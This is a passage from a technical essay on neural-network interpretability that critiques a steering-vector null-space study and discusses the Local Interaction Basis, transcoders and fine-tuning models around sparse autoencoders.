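Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the activation differences over 50 contrasting pairs of prompts to get a steering vector v. They compared steering with v against steering with v plus a random perpendicular vector, and scored the generated texts with pretrained classifiers. The average difference between the two had a Cohen's d of about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and values below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible.

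But a vector perpendicular to v is not necessarily in the null space. In the small example, (1, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 1), but adding it raises 2h₁ − h₂ by 3. The same thing seems to have happened in the real models. Adding a perpendicular vector as long as v moved Llama's logits 54 to 84 per cent as much as steering with v had, and Qwen's 85 to 105 per cent as much. Vectors in the null space would have left the linearized logits unchanged.

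Venkatesh and Kurapath put more weight on another comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to v changed the logits less than replacing v with a random vector did. The ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen. But simple geometry predicts such a ratio without any null space. If all the vectors moved the logits equally far in perpendicular directions, adding one would produce a shift of length 1 and replacing v would produce a shift of √2, which gives a ratio of 0.71.

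Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of the null space from the covariance of activations on 200 prompts, counting directions with almost no variance. A covariance matrix computed from 200 vectors has rank at most 199, so this method would have counted most of Llama's 4,096 dimensions as null regardless of how the network used them. Low variance also doesn't imply low influence, since a later layer can respond strongly to a direction along which activations vary little. They acknowledge that they did not verify that their estimated null space matches the null space of J.

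They also compared v with the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores were again similar. This result is hard to interpret because PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, and reversing the sign should roughly reverse the component's effect. If the vectors had strong effects, about half the components should have pushed the trait the wrong way, unless the researchers chose the signs to avoid this. The scores would also be similar if neither vector affected them much.

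The study still supports the narrower conclusion that interventions that change the logits substantially and in different ways can get nearly the same score on a trait, so we can't tell from the score which of them, if any, follows the model's own representation. Choosing the shortest vector that works would remove the ambiguity, but a vector's length depends on the coordinates, so we would have to justify the choice of inner product.

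### Choosing a basis from the next layer

Gradients show which directions affect later layers, and a decomposition can use them directly. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, propose a method (LIB) that works backwards through the network. It uses ordinary PCA for the last layer and then repeats these steps for each earlier one:

1. Centre and whiten the activations, dropping directions with almost no variance.
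2. For every input, compute the Jacobian J of the next layer's features with respect to the whitened activations.
3. Average JᵀJ over the inputs and find the eigenvectors of the result.
4. Drop the eigenvectors with eigenvalues near zero, and scale the others by the square roots of their eigenvalues.

For a unit direction v, the average of vᵀJᵀJv is the average squared change in the next layer's features per unit step along v. LIB therefore ranks directions by their effect on the next layer, whereas PCA ranks them by variance. If the eigenvalues are distinct, the whitening ensures that an invertible linear change of a layer's coordinates can change only the signs of the feature values.

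In the network that depends only on 2h₁ − h₂, suppose the activations are the sum of two independent sources, z₁ along (2, 1) and z₂ along (1, 2). Then 2h₁ − h₂ = 3z₁, so LIB keeps one feature, proportional to z₁, and drops the rest. PCA would mix the two sources, as before.

However, LIB shares a weakness with PCA, because its directions must be perpendicular after whitening even if the next layer's are not. Suppose the next layer has two features, z₁ and z₁ + z₂. Then JᵀJ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and its leading eigenvector gives the reading 0.85z₁ + 0.53z₂, which matches neither feature. If two eigenvalues are equal, the corresponding directions are arbitrary, as in PCA.

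Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA on several networks. The first was a small transformer that adds two numbers and returns the remainder after division by 113. Networks usually solve this task with waves of a few frequencies. Over five training runs, about 14 of the PCA features in the middle layer appeared irrelevant to the output, compared with 3 of the LIB features. But LIB was better than PCA at isolating single frequencies in only one run.

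LIB did best on small networks that classify CIFAR-10 images. In each layer, it found a single direction that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread the distinction over several. Bushnaq and colleagues then tested whether the network relies on this direction to tell animals from vehicles. They set the value along it to the average for the image's true category, and the network's accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. If the network does rely on this direction, a gain is unsurprising, because the correction used the true labels.

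The advantage largely disappeared in GPT-2 Small. The first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, and PCA gave much the same result. Most of the other directions Bushnaq and colleagues examined were hard to interpret with either method. They conclude that LIB in its current form is not applicable to large language models. Superposition may be one reason, since LIB returns at most one feature per dimension. They chose this limit to test whether a simpler account than superposition would be enough.

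Other methods combine information about the computation with large dictionaries. A transcoder, as Barez and colleagues describe it, uses a sparse code to predict a feedforward block's output from its input, so its atoms have to capture what the block computes. Cross-layer transcoders also predict the outputs of the blocks in all later layers. When researchers replaced every feedforward block in an 18-layer transformer with cross-layer transcoders, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half the prompts. Even accurate predictions would not show how the network computes its outputs, because a transcoder could compute the same outputs differently.

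### Changing the network to fit the dictionary

All these methods look for directions in a network without changing it. Another option is to choose the dictionary first and then train the network to use it. When researchers replace a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, the model's predictions get worse because the reconstruction is imperfect. In *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025) kept the SAE fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it, using low-rank changes to the weights. On models from the Gemma family, this removed 30 to 55 per cent of the increase in loss caused by inserting the SAE.

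When the reconstruction replaces a layer's activations, later layers receive exactly Dz from that layer, a sparse combination of dictionary atoms. The assumption of perfect reconstruction, which ordinary SAEs never meet, therefore holds there by construction.

Barez and colleagues report that Miller and colleagues go further, fine-tuning the model and the SAE together while forcing the atoms to be perpendicular. If the atoms are exactly perpendicular and have unit length, multiplying Dz by Dᵀ returns z, so each activation vector has only one code. But there can be no more such atoms than dimensions, so the method loses the main advantage of a large dictionary. Unique codes also don't make the dictionary itself unique, because any rotation of the atoms gives another dictionary with unique codes. Only sparsity or the training process could favour one of these dictionaries over another.

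Fine-tuning therefore builds structure into the network, so finding that structure afterwards is not evidence that the original network had it. Two SAEs trained from different seeds can share fewer than half their atoms, and if researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model around each, both copies might work well with different dictionaries. This may not matter to someone who wants to deploy an interpretable model, as long as the SAE stays in place and the model remains capable. But explaining the original model would require testing the adapted model's features there too, for instance by checking that the same interventions have the same effects.
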